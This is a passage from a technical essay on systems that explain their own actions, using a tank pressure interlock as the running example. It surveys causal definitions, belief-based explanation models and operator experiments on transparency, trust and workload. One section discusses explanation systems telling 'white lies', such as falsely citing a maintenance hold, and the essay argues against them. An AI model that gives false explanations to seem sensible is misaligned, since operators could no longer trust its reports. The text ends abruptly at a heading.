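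In the traffic case, the contradictory group included the car's assumptions that it had detected a pedestrian and that a car must stop for a pedestrian. Removing either would have resolved the contradiction, and the algorithm reported the detection. In the tank case, it could similarly report either the reading of 6.3 bar or the interlock rule. A supervisor who knows about the interlock needs the reading, but one who has never heard of it needs the rule, just as the Lion Air crew needed to know about MCAS. The algorithm returns only one explanation, and the weights determine which.

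### Two reasons to close

Suppose the maintenance team has scheduled a hold on the tank, which also shuts the inlet valve, and the hold takes effect at 14:02:00, exactly when the interlock trips. The program repeats its test for each reason:

| Case | Pressure above 6.0 bar | Hold on | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | Yes | Closed |
| Without the high pressure | No | Yes | Closed |
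| Without the hold | Yes | No | Closed |
| Without either | No | No | Open |

Lawyers call this the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Here the pressure fails the test because the hold would have closed the valve anyway. The hold also fails, because the interlock would have closed it. A program that relied on this test would report that neither the pressure nor the hold caused the valve to close.

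This difficulty concerns actual causes, the events that brought about one particular outcome, and not the general rule that high pressure shuts the valve. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. The tank's program uses a later revision, from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

The definition applies to a model made of variables and equations, where each equation calculates one variable from others. For the tank, the variables are P (the pressure passed 6.0 bar), H (the hold is on) and C (the valve is closed), and the equation is C = P or H. A set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

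1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
2. There are different values for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome does not occur when X takes the different values and W keeps the values it actually had.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The but-for test is the special case in which X is a single fact and W is empty. For the tank, changing P alone leaves the valve closed, whether or not the program fixes H at its actual value, so the high pressure alone is not a cause. The same is true of the hold. Changing both opens the valve, and no smaller change does, so under the definition the high pressure and the hold are together a cause, and each is part of it.

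The 2001 and 2005 versions give a different result because they allow the program to set W to values it did not actually have. With the hold switched off, the pressure decides whether the valve closes, so the pressure counts as a cause by itself. By a similar argument, so does the hold. Halpern gives the same analysis of a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start it.

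The modified version suits the supervisor better because it distinguishes this case, where either condition alone keeps the valve shut, from one in which the valve closes only if both conditions hold. Here it returns the two conditions as a pair, and the supervisor has to remove both to open the valve. If the valve closed only when both held, it would return two separate causes, and removing either would be enough. The message must make clear which situation applies, since "because of the pressure and the hold" could describe either. "The interlock and a maintenance hold are each keeping the valve shut" is clearer. The algorithm by Alkhiyami and colleagues should also return both reasons, because it continues removing assumptions until the contradiction is gone.

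Now suppose the hold starts at 14:05, when the interlock has already closed the valve, and at 14:10 somebody asks what shut the tank off. The but-for test fails again, because without the high pressure the hold would have shut the valve before 14:10. Yet the interlock clearly closed the valve. Halpern's standard example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first, but Billy's would otherwise have broken it.

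The solution is to add variables that record what each order did. The interlock moved the valve, but the hold didn't, because the valve was already shut. The program fixes "the hold moved the valve" at its actual value, "no", and removes the high pressure. The valve then stays open, so the pressure is a cause. The hold is not a cause, because removing it changes nothing, whichever variables the program fixes. If the question is instead what is keeping the valve shut at 14:10, the hold matters as much as the interlock.

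The answer therefore depends on the variables in the model. Halpern shows that if the model has extra variables recording whether the fire started from the match alone, the lightning alone or both, each part of a cause becomes a full cause. He considers this a feature, because including such variables indicates that the modeller cares how the fire started. As a result, two suppliers could apply the same definition correctly and deliver controllers that give a plant owner different answers.

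The definition also counts too many things as causes. If the interlock's limit is a variable, the limit of 6.0 bar is also a cause of the closure, since the interlock would not have tripped at 6.3 bar if the limit had been 6.5 bar. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) notes that the definition leaves out what is normal, what is relevant and what contrast the listener has in mind. The tank's program can partly make up for this by using the metamodel to report events first and design values only on request.

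Feedback needs special treatment because Halpern's definition excludes models in which variables affect each other in a circle, as the tank's level and valve do. The usual remedy is to use a separate variable for each moment, so that the valve at 14:01:50 affects the level at 14:02:00, which affects the valve at 14:02:00. This removes the circle but makes the model larger, since five quantities recorded every ten seconds for an hour become 1,800 variables.

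### What would happen if?

The supervisor will probably ask next about a possible action, such as "What if I switch to manual and open the valve?" The controller can answer this from the metamodel alone. The interlock overrides manual control, so the valve would stay shut.

Suppose the supervisor waits until the pressure has fallen to 5.4 bar and the level to 1.3 m, then asks what would happen after a reset. The program has to run the metamodel and the plant model together. At each step it calculates the valve command from the metamodel's rules, then the next level and pressure from the plant model. The level loop's formula gives 120 percent, so the valve opens fully. If the plant model predicts that the pressure then rises by 0.04 bar per second, the pressure will pass 6.0 bar after about 15 seconds, and the interlock will shut the valve again.

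The supervisor can then try alternatives without affecting the tank. With a temporary setpoint of 1.2 m, the formula gives an opening of 40 percent. If the plant model predicts that the pressure stays below 6.0 bar at that opening, the tank will slowly refill without another trip.

The accuracy of these answers depends on the plant model. If the true rate were 0.03 or 0.05 bar per second, the valve would shut after 20 or 12 seconds respectively. The warning against a simple reset would still be right, but the predicted time would be wrong, so the program should present the time as approximate.

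Blumreiter and colleagues suggest running their scenarios forward in a similar way to tell the waiting driver when the road will be free. This requires assumptions about other drivers, whose behavior is harder to model than a tank. *SmartEx* describes a smart-home tool, FORTNIoT, that already simulates which household rules will fire and explains the predicted changes.

### Limits and computing cost

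Each method leaves some questions unanswered because of what it stores or calculates:

| Method | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|
| Hand-made tree | Questions about unforeseen causes, the order of events or the future |
| Annotated scenarios | Why something did not happen |
| Cause-and-effect chains | What came before the point where the chain was cut |
| Local explainers | Why a device did something that follows no simple rule |
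| Goal models with claims | Why a fixed rule acted on one occasion |
| Graph history | What would have happened if conditions had been different |
| Mismatch algorithm | Why the system did something the recipient expected |
| Actual-cause search | Why the designers chose a rule |

Following a tree or a chain takes little computing because people or programs did the work earlier. Searching a history takes longer as the history grows. In the test by Parra-Ullauri and colleagues, the simulation took 37.5 minutes without an explanation facility and 43.5 minutes when the query searched the full history at every step. When the database marked interesting moments as they occurred, the simulation took 38.4 minutes, about 2 percent more than the time without explanations. Designers have to decide in advance what counts as interesting, so an unexpected question still requires the slow search.

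The time that Alkhiyami and colleagues' algorithm takes depends heavily on how many steps it must consider. It took 0.22 seconds for a wind turbine model with ten states and seven steps, but 71.5 seconds for one with 31 states and 28 steps. Adding more machines of the same kind increased the time much less, and ten cars took only 0.60 seconds. The researchers consider solving such problems at run time infeasible and plan to store explanations in advance for the problems they expect. This would be fast, but it would share the hand-made tree's main weakness, that somebody has to foresee the problem.

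Halpern proves that deciding whether a single fact is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete, so the computing time of every known method grows steeply in the worst case. The program may have to try every choice of W, and 30 other variables allow about a billion choices. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) describes how to use a standard logic solver for the check, but somebody must first propose the cause to check. Reyd and colleagues add that the solver methods work only with yes-or-no variables and complete equations.

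Reyd and colleagues use a program to search for the causes. It tries changes to the variables, keeps the most promising ones and extends them. A faster version uses the diagram of which variable affects which to work backwards from the outcome. They tested it on a model of attackers stealing a computer's master key. It found all the causes in about 0.02 seconds with two attackers, and in about 1.2 seconds and some 60,000 runs of the model with ten.

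The faster version relies on a complete diagram. With one, it found exactly the right causes in all 300 small random models, but this fell to 40 percent of the models when the researchers removed up to one link per variable and 14 percent when they removed up to two. Adding false links only slowed the search. An engineer who is unsure whether one part of a plant affects another is therefore safer including the link.

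*CIRCE* (2024) simulates situations close to the event and estimates a single cause from the results, without building a full diagram. According to Akbari and Drechsler, the estimate can become unstable when it relies on rare cases. This could affect explanations of a pressure above 6.0 bar, which should be rare. They also report a lack of studies comparing how long different methods take to produce an explanation. The timings above come from different problems on different computers, so they don't show which method is fastest.

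An answer within a second or two is fast enough for a supervisor who has perhaps a minute to decide. The tank's program could show the interlock's trip immediately and then check whether anything else is holding the valve shut. If it finds the maintenance hold, it has to correct a message the supervisor may already have acted on. It would be safer to note in the first message that the check is still running.

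## Fitting the answer to what the supervisor already believes

The program's full reply about 14:02 has four sentences, which give the cause of the closure, the interlock's priority, the reason for the limit and the condition for a reset. A supervisor who knows the tank well and has just looked at the pressure display may need none of them, but an engineer who inspects the tank the next morning will need more.

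### One event, several listeners

Schwammberger and Klös list some of the people who may ask about the same behaviour: a user who has to work with the system, an engineer looking for a failure, and a lawyer or member of the public who wants to know whether the system caused an accident. For the tank, their needs would differ roughly like this:

| Listener | Has to decide | Needs from the controller |
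|---|---|---|
| Supervisor at 14:02 | What to do about the valve and the pressure | The reading, the rule that acted and what will release the valve |
| Engineer the next morning | Whether a part or a rule needs changing | Which sensor gave the reading, how long the valve took to close, and why the limit is 6.0 bar |
| Investigator months later | Why people and equipment acted as they did | The order of events, the source of each command, and what the screen showed the supervisor |

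The investigator's needs affect what the controller must store. In *History-Aware Explanations*, Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues added a field to their history database that records whether the system or a person made each decision. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) recommends logging the explanations along with the actions. Without that log, an investigator could find out that the interlock tripped but not whether anybody had told the supervisor.

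A listener model is the system's stored description of the person it is answering. In the MAB-EX scheme, Blumreiter and colleagues call it a recipient model and use it to record preferences, such as whether to answer in text or speech and how much detail to give. It can describe one person or a group, such as engineers. The system can revise it when someone's follow-up questions show that they want more.

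The listener model needs to record the supervisor's beliefs as well as their preferences, because preferences alone don't determine which facts the program can safely leave out. This record covers which metamodel entries the supervisor knows, which readings they have seen, and what the controller has already told them.

### Explanation as a change in beliefs

Fey, Fränzle and Drechsler (2022), in *Self-Explanation in Systems of Systems*, propose a formal framework in which the listener may be a person or another machine. As *Behavior-Driven Explainability* restates it, the listener A has a model M_A of how the system behaves and a set of beliefs B_A about the situation. T is the event in question. A needs an explanation when T does not follow from M_A and B_A. An explanation is then a piece of information X for which

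M_A, B_A + X ⊨ T

The symbol ⊨ means that T follows from everything to its left. Suppose the supervisor knows both of the tank's rules and the level but has not looked at the pressure. Together with "the pressure is 6.3 bar", these beliefs imply that the valve is shut. If the supervisor wrongly believes that the pressure is still 5.6 bar, the new figure has to replace the old one. In the framework, B_A ⊕ X denotes this replacement, and X is called a counterfactual explanation.

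The formula does not limit the length of X, so the tank's whole manual plus the reading would qualify. It also does not require X to be true, so "A colleague switched to manual and shut the valve" would imply T even if no colleague had done so. The framework's only safeguard against false explanations is that the explaining system derives X from its own model and beliefs.

### The smallest sufficient change

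Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, add both missing restrictions. They study robots that plan a series of actions, and argue that a robot's plan puzzles people when their model of the robot differs from its own. In their example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm before driving off, or it may topple over. Somebody who does not know this would think the step pointless.

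In their notation, M_R is the robot's model, M_H is the human's model of the robot, and π\* is the robot's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of a plan according to a model, and C\*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal according to that model. The robot's plan is the cheapest in M_R but not in M_H. The function Γ breaks a model down into single statements, such as "driving requires a tucked arm". The shortest complete explanation E is

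E = arg min |Γ(M̂) Δ Γ(M_H)|, subject to C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

Here M̂ is the human's model after the explanation, and Δ is the set of statements that appear in one list but not the other. The formula therefore selects the fewest changes that make the robot's plan optimal in the human's revised model. Another condition permits only changes that agree with the robot's model, which keeps the explanation honest. For Fetch, the single statement about the tucked arm is enough.

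The tank's interlock follows a rule and does not compare plans, so the method needs a small adaptation. Let a valve command cost 0 if the rules in a given model call for it, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the supervisor knows the level loop and the interlock but does not know that the pressure has passed 6.0 bar, or that a tripped interlock stays tripped until somebody presses reset. The supervisor assumes the valve will reopen by itself when the pressure drops.

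| Facts given to the supervisor | Changes | Command the supervisor's model then predicts | Cost of closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Open to 90% | 1 |
| The pressure has passed 6.0 bar | 1 | Shut | 0 |
| The interlock needs a reset | 1 | Open to 90% | 1 |
| Both | 2 | Shut | 0 |

The pressure alone makes the closure sensible, so the program reports the pressure and leaves out the reset.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the method on standard planning problems without human participants, creating the "human" models by deleting random parts of the planner's model. In block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, the explanation needed two or three changes. In delivery problems with five differences, it needed four or all five. For one of the block problems, the search took 18.5 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

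The method also assumes that people can reason as well as the planner does. A supervisor who learns that the pressure is high still has to remember the interlock and realise that it overrides the level loop, perhaps while dealing with another alarm.

### What the shortest explanation leaves out

An explanation can be sufficient and still leave false beliefs in place. The person watching Fetch also does not know that the robot must crouch before driving, or that tucking in the arm makes it crouch automatically. If they later learn only that it must crouch, the plan looks wrong again because it seems to lack a crouch. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer, "monotonic" explanation, which remains sufficient whatever else the person learns about the robot's model.

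This remedy does not help at the tank. Learning about the reset would not make the closure at 14:02 puzzling again, so the monotonic explanation still includes only the pressure. But the supervisor is waiting for a valve that will not open. The level was falling by a centimetre every ten seconds before the trip, and at that rate the tank would be empty before 14:30. The crew of Asiana flight 214 were in a similar position with their automatic throttle.

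A better remedy is to require the explanation to cover more than the closure. If the supervisor's revised model has to predict the valve's behaviour for the next half hour, the program must report both facts. Giving the reset rule extra weight would not have this effect. Chakraborti and colleagues let designers weight the changes, but the weights only help to choose between sufficient explanations, so the search would still leave out a fact that the closure does not require.

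The condition that keeps explanations truthful is also easy to remove. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without it, a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model. At the tank, the false statement "there is a maintenance hold" would make the closure seem sensible. A supervisor who has never heard of the interlock would need both the rule and the reading for a true explanation, so a program that looked only for the shortest explanation would choose the false one.

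Some researchers consider white lies acceptable in certain cases. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a rescuer in a collapsed building whose teammate has an old map and cannot see the reason for a detour. The true explanation has to list every pile of rubble on the direct route, and a white lie would be quicker. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, report that lay people in user studies seemed open to such lies if they were guaranteed to benefit the team.

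Nobody can give that guarantee in a control room. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that the system itself may have a faulty sensor, and that people may forgive an honest mistake more easily than a lie. A false report of a hold could also lead someone to try to cancel it while the pressure was still rising. The specification should therefore make honesty a fixed requirement, particularly since suppliers may have an incentive to provide whatever answers satisfy supervisors.

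### Estimating what the supervisor believes

Both formal accounts need the listener's beliefs as an input. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the human's model is available, but acknowledge that in practice a robot would have to learn it. The tank's program could estimate the supervisor's beliefs from training records, earlier messages and the screens the supervisor has opened. All of this evidence is weak, since a message can stay on a screen unread.

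Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each uncertain belief. k uncertain beliefs give 2^k possible listener models. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it is sufficient. Suppose the program estimates a 90 percent chance that the supervisor knows about the interlock and, independently, a 30 percent chance that they have seen the pressure.

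| Message | Sufficient if the supervisor | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Knows the interlock and has seen the pressure | 0.27 |
| "The interlock shuts the valve above 6.0 bar" | Has seen the pressure | 0.30 |
| "The pressure is 6.3 bar" | Knows the interlock | 0.90 |
| Both sentences | Is in any of the four situations | 1.00 |

The last message is safe but will usually tell the supervisor something they already know. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust. The alternative is to ask first, as in one of their examples, where a robot asks its commander whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, the robot has nothing left to explain. Asking first would suit the engineer the next morning, but at 14:02 the supervisor would take as long to read the question as the answer.

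If the program has no basis for estimating what the supervisor knows, it can assume that they have a simplified version of the metamodel, or none at all, and wait for a question. A question such as "Why not leave it half open?" shows which alternative the supervisor has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a way to answer such questions without knowing the user's model, by adding the user's alternative to the planning problem as a constraint. The tank's program could similarly simulate a half-open valve and display the resulting pressure. *Providing personalized Explanations* (2023) uses feedback instead. The listener indicates which parts of an explanation they understood, and the explainer updates its estimate of what they know.

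Overestimating what the supervisor knows is worse than underestimating it. An underestimate means the supervisor spends a few seconds reading something familiar, while an overestimate gives them a true sentence that explains nothing, and the program may never detect the failure. Boeing overestimated pilots in the same way with MCAS. At the tank, the program could make this mistake after a change of shift if the new supervisor works under a colleague's login. In an emergency, the program should therefore use the version for people who know less, and keep it short.

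Sometimes the supervisor is right and the controller is wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues describe RADAR, a planning assistant that lets users such as fire commanders reject any part of an explanation. In their example, RADAR justifies its plan by stating that the commander must alert the fire chief before sending out either rescuers or big engines. The commander accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines, so RADAR corrects its model and replans. A supervisor who knows that somebody fitted a doubtful pressure sensor this morning should be able to object in the same way. At the tank, however, the objection should lead to a sensor check and must not release the interlock.

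### When to explain

Explaining an action beforehand gives people a chance to prevent it. *A Survey of Explainable AI* gives the example of a car that announces a turn so that the person inside can take the wheel if the car has missed a pedestrian. It adds that the car should not announce every turn.

The tank allows little time for a warning. The pressure rose from 5.6 to 5.9 bar in the ten seconds before 14:01:50, or 0.03 bar per second. A warning at 5.9 bar would have come about three seconds before the pressure reached the 6.0 bar limit, and one at 5.6 bar about thirteen seconds before. A lower threshold would give more time but also more false warnings, because the pressure can pass the threshold and fall again without reaching the limit.

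The deadline for an explanation given after the event depends on who it is for. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) allows seconds for explaining what a car has detected, but minutes to years for analysing a finished trip.

Unprompted explanations reach supervisors who would not think to ask, but they interrupt other work. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) notes that fuller explanations can also increase a driver's workload. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) suggests alerting drivers only when the car starts a change of mode, conditions change substantially, the driver has to take over, or a sensor fails. By this standard, the controller should send an unprompted message when the interlock trips, but not when the level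 loop makes routine corrections.

The program can also give an explanation in stages. At 14:02 it could display "Pressure above 6.0 bar. Valve shut until you reset it." When the pressure falls below 5.5 bar, it could add that the supervisor can now press reset. The supervisor then knows early enough to plan for the reset, and gets a reminder when they can do it.

Choosing when to send a message requires some idea of what the supervisor is attending to. Bairy and Fränzle (2023) predict where a person is likely to look with an attention model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. They treat the timing of a message as a game against chance and compute the strategy that causes the least workload. *Optimising Timing of Explanations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bairy, 2025) develops the approach for car passengers. In a control room, such a strategy might hold back a message while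 the supervisor deals with another alarm. An explanation of the reason behind the limit could reasonably wait, but a warning that the valve will shut in thirteen seconds is useless once the valve has shut.

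## What experiments with operators have found

Designers who decide what to tell a supervisor, and when, assume that the information will help. Human factors researchers have tested versions of this assumption since at least the early 2000s, usually under the name "transparency". They call an automated system transparent if its operator can see its goals, activities, reasons or predictions. A program that answers "why?" would make the tank's controller more transparent, but so would a diagram or a line of prepared text, and most experiments have tested simpler displays like these.

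Experimenters distinguish understanding, trust, workload and error detection because an explanation can improve one and worsen another. When the tank's program reports that the pressure passed 6.0 bar, the supervisor may understand the closure better and trust the controller more, but have less time for another alarm. The supervisor may also still miss a faulty pressure sensor. Experimenters often measure understanding as "situation awareness", which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

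### Interlocks and automated procedures in nuclear plants

The experiments closest to the tank used licensed nuclear operators. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three, all with operating crews in full-scope simulators of a nuclear power plant. In the first two, the displays showed crews what small automatic devices in the plant were doing. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes similar devices in an earlier simulator. These include interlocks, controllers, limitations and protections that keep values within bounds, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

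Crews performed better when the displays showed what the automation was doing. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that such displays can make up for much of the harm done by hidden automation of single components. The tank's level loop and interlock are automation of this kind, so this is the most direct evidence for showing the supervisor which rule is moving the valve.

Skjerve, Strand and Saarni (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, had earlier tested the same idea at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Licensed operators in a full-scale simulator dealt with two types of automation malfunction. One interface gave them graphical and verbal feedback about what the automation was doing, and the other left them to infer it. The first of two experiments found no clear difference in how well the operators and the automation performed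 together, but the researchers learned from it what to change in the design. The second experiment found a clear difference. These may be the same two experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson reported later. If so, the evidence comes from one research programme, and the first result was weaker as first reported than the later summary suggests.

Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment tested automation that carried out whole procedures and showed crews what it was doing on its own displays. The researchers could not reproduce the benefit. Jamieson and Skraaning describe what appears to be the same study, run at Halden in 2009. The automation brought the plant from a cold start to 50 percent of reactor power. The operators, who had never worked with automation that ran the whole plant, stepped in when something failed.

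There are several possible reasons for the failure. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the 2009 experiment as a case in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. But the researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty, so a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. There may also have been little to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for occasions when crews had lost track of the plant, found 17 probable cases and 127 in which crews had kept up, and concluded that the decline they had expected had not occurred.

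A plant owner can reasonably conclude from this that displays about individual interlocks are worth having, but the case for a running commentary from a program that operates the plant is much weaker.

### Catching wrong advice

To test whether explanations help people catch a machine's errors, an experiment has to include such errors. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to play an operator who sends unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended Plan A and gave Plan B as the alternative. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for the commander's wishes or for intelligence reports that the participant had seen.

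Every participant worked with three versions of the agent. The most basic showed only the plans. The next added the reasons for the recommendation, such as the vehicles' speed and how well they could cover the area. The fullest version added what the agent was unsure of, for example how fog would affect speed. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the results, from which these rates follow:

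| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation when it was right | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected the recommendation when it was wrong | 55% | 67% | 81% |

Someone who always followed the agent would have chosen the right plan in five missions out of eight, or about 63 percent. With the two rows weighted in that proportion, participants did little better when they saw only the plans, choosing correctly in about 68 percent of missions. That rose to about 80 percent with reasons and about 86 percent with reasons and uncertainty.

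The reasons helped about equally whether the recommendation was right or wrong, but the statement of uncertainty helped almost only when the recommendation was wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs help. At the tank, such a statement would note that the reading of 6.3 bar comes from the only pressure sensor, so nothing else in the system can confirm it. Mercado and colleagues also found that neither workload nor response time rose with transparency.

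More information does not always have this effect. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016) in which participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while answering radio messages and watching for threats. An agent recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a reason such as "Dense Fog", and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and how long ago the report had come in. The second group accepted fewer wrong recommendations than either of the others. Adding the age of the report cancelled most of the gain. The three groups did not differ in how often they rejected correct recommendations.

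Wright and colleagues thought that including a report's age made the message ambiguous, although age should help operators judge a report, since fog may have lifted in the meantime. Bhaskara suggests that too much information can make operators complacent. The comparison with Mercado and colleagues points to another possibility, because their agent stated its uncertainty directly, whereas the convoy operators had to work out what an hour-old report meant while doing two other jobs.

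In these two military experiments, giving reasons made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Outside control tasks, explanations can have the opposite effect. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of written reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

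Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a way to reconcile such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They ran five studies with 731 participants, most of whom had to find the way out of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations led participants to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the answer easy to check. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

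This fits Mercado's experiment, where participants could compare the agent's reasons with messages they already had. It is less encouraging for a tank with only one pressure sensor. "The pressure reached 6.3 bar" is a clear reason, but the supervisor has nothing in the control room to check it against. With a second gauge, the same sentence would help the supervisor catch a fault.

### Understanding, rated and tested

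Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, studied explanations of the behaviour of an underwater vehicle that its operators cannot see and can contact only intermittently. An expert watched videos of missions and explained aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did, and the researchers turned this account into a tree of causes like the one for the narrow road. To answer operators' questions, a program checks the tree against the mission's history and current state, and gives a level of confidence for each possible reason. For instance, a vehicle that is spiralling upwards may be about to take a satellite position fix or may be moving to a safe depth.

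The 21 participants all worked with software for such vehicles. Each watched three recorded missions in which an operator questioned the system. Seven saw answers that gave several reasons in detail, seven saw answers that gave a single detailed reason, and seven saw answers that gave several brief reasons.

| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
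| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Explanations with several brief reasons received the highest ratings for understanding, and those with a single reason scored lowest on every measure. Only the differences in understanding were statistically significant. In one mission, the most likely cause changed between the first answer and the next, so a system that gave only its best guess would have named the wrong cause at first. The tank's program runs the same risk if it reports the interlock before it finishes checking for a maintenance hold.

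The study was small, which makes its other limits worse. It had no group without explanations, so it compares styles of explanation but cannot show that any of them is better than no explanation. Nobody operated a vehicle. Participants rated their own understanding, and they had already rated their knowledge above 6 out of 7 before they began. Blumreiter and colleagues, who include Chiyah Garcia, later cited this line of work as having improved the fidelity of operators' mental models. Ratings cannot establish that, because someone with a confident but mistaken picture of the vehicle would also give high ratings.

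Other researchers have asked people questions with right and wrong answers. In an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that Bhaskara reviews, participants monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers and answered questions about it. They did better when the display included the robot's reasons and the outcomes it predicted, but this advantage disappeared when the display also showed the robot's uncertainty. Skraaning and colleagues point out that the effects were small. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, it was information about uncertainty that helped people reject bad plans, although the two experiments measured different things. Showing uncertainty may help people decide whether to follow advice without improving their understanding of the situation.

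The best test of understanding among trained vehicle operators comes from shipping. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. The designs for presenting this information showed the system's reasoning in layers and were based on observations and interviews with 11 navigators and workshops with 5. In the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and takes this as support for giving supervisors insight into a system's reasoning. The navigators only interpreted traffic situations and did not have to take over a ship.

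Two further studies used recorded or staged robot missions. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, online participants watched robots fail to complete an inspection. Explanations that included the mission's history increased trust and confidence and helped people keep an accurate picture of the robot, but only under certain conditions. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) showed videos of marine robots to 21 people from the robotics industry and universities and asked them about events at set moments.

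Gavriilidis and colleagues wanted to compare explanations of what the robot was doing, what it would do if something changed, and why it was not doing something else. Captions explained what the robot was doing, but participants had to select a question to get either of the other types. Any difference between the types could therefore come from having to ask as much as from the content. Whether operators have to ask for an explanation is also important in itself for a self-explaining controller.

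### Workload

Neither Mercado and colleagues nor van de Merwe and colleagues found an increase in workload, but Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) reported a large one in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Their participants, 24 qualified US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, did four jobs at once in a simple simulation: pressing buttons when lights came on, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks.

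A program estimated the aviator's workload from the combination of tasks in progress and predicted it five seconds ahead. When the estimate crossed a limit, the program chose the task that would help most to automate. In some sessions it took over the task, and in others it suggested the change and left the decision to the aviator. In half the sessions, a "transparent" display also showed the state of the automation and the reasons for its choices. Every aviator experienced all four combinations of automation and display.

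Vogl and colleagues had predicted that the transparent display would lower workload, improve situation awareness and raise trust. Workload rose instead, a large effect by the usual standards of such research (η² = 0.35, where η² is roughly the share of the variation that a factor accounts for). The aviators also handled several tasks less efficiently and monitored less well. They understood and anticipated the situation better when the display left out the rationale (η² = 0.29). Being able to accept or refuse the change of control improved their understanding, and this effect was much larger than the display's (η² = 0.58).

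The results are hard to dismiss, since the participants were trained and the researchers had expected the opposite. They probably differ from those of the other experiments because the operators were doing different work. Mercado's participants were judging a recommendation, so the reasons for it bore directly on their decision. The aviators were busy with four tasks, and the rationale for handing one over did not help them do the others.

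Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving such information off the screen by default and showing it on demand, or only in selected phases of flight. This favors a controller that answers questions over one that comments continuously. It also suggests some caution about the unprompted message at 14:02, which would arrive while the supervisor was busy. Unlike most of the information on the aviators' display, however, that message would concern a decision its reader has to make.

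In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested spoken messages in a driving simulator whose car could brake by itself. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Drivers who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred the message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely, but the combined message increased their negative feelings, so the message drivers preferred was not the safest one.

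### Trust

Trust does not reliably change with the other outcomes. In Mercado's experiment, according to Bhaskara, it increased only when the agent stated its uncertainty. In Selkowitz's, it increased when the agent gave its reasons, and adding its uncertainty did not increase it further. Chiyah Garcia's participants reported the most trust when explanations gave several detailed reasons and the most understanding when they gave several brief ones, although the difference in trust was not statistically significant. The Army aviators' trust depended mainly on whether they could refuse a change of control, and the transparent display alone had no statistically significant effect on it.

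These findings are difficult to compare because more trust is not always better. Designers should want trust that rises when the controller is right and falls when it is wrong. Measuring that requires a controller that is sometimes wrong, as in Mercado's missions, and a record of what people did in both cases. A questionnaire at the end of the session can measure only average trust. In Bansal's experiment, people accepted both right and wrong answers more readily after an explanation.

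### The reviews, and why their verdicts differ

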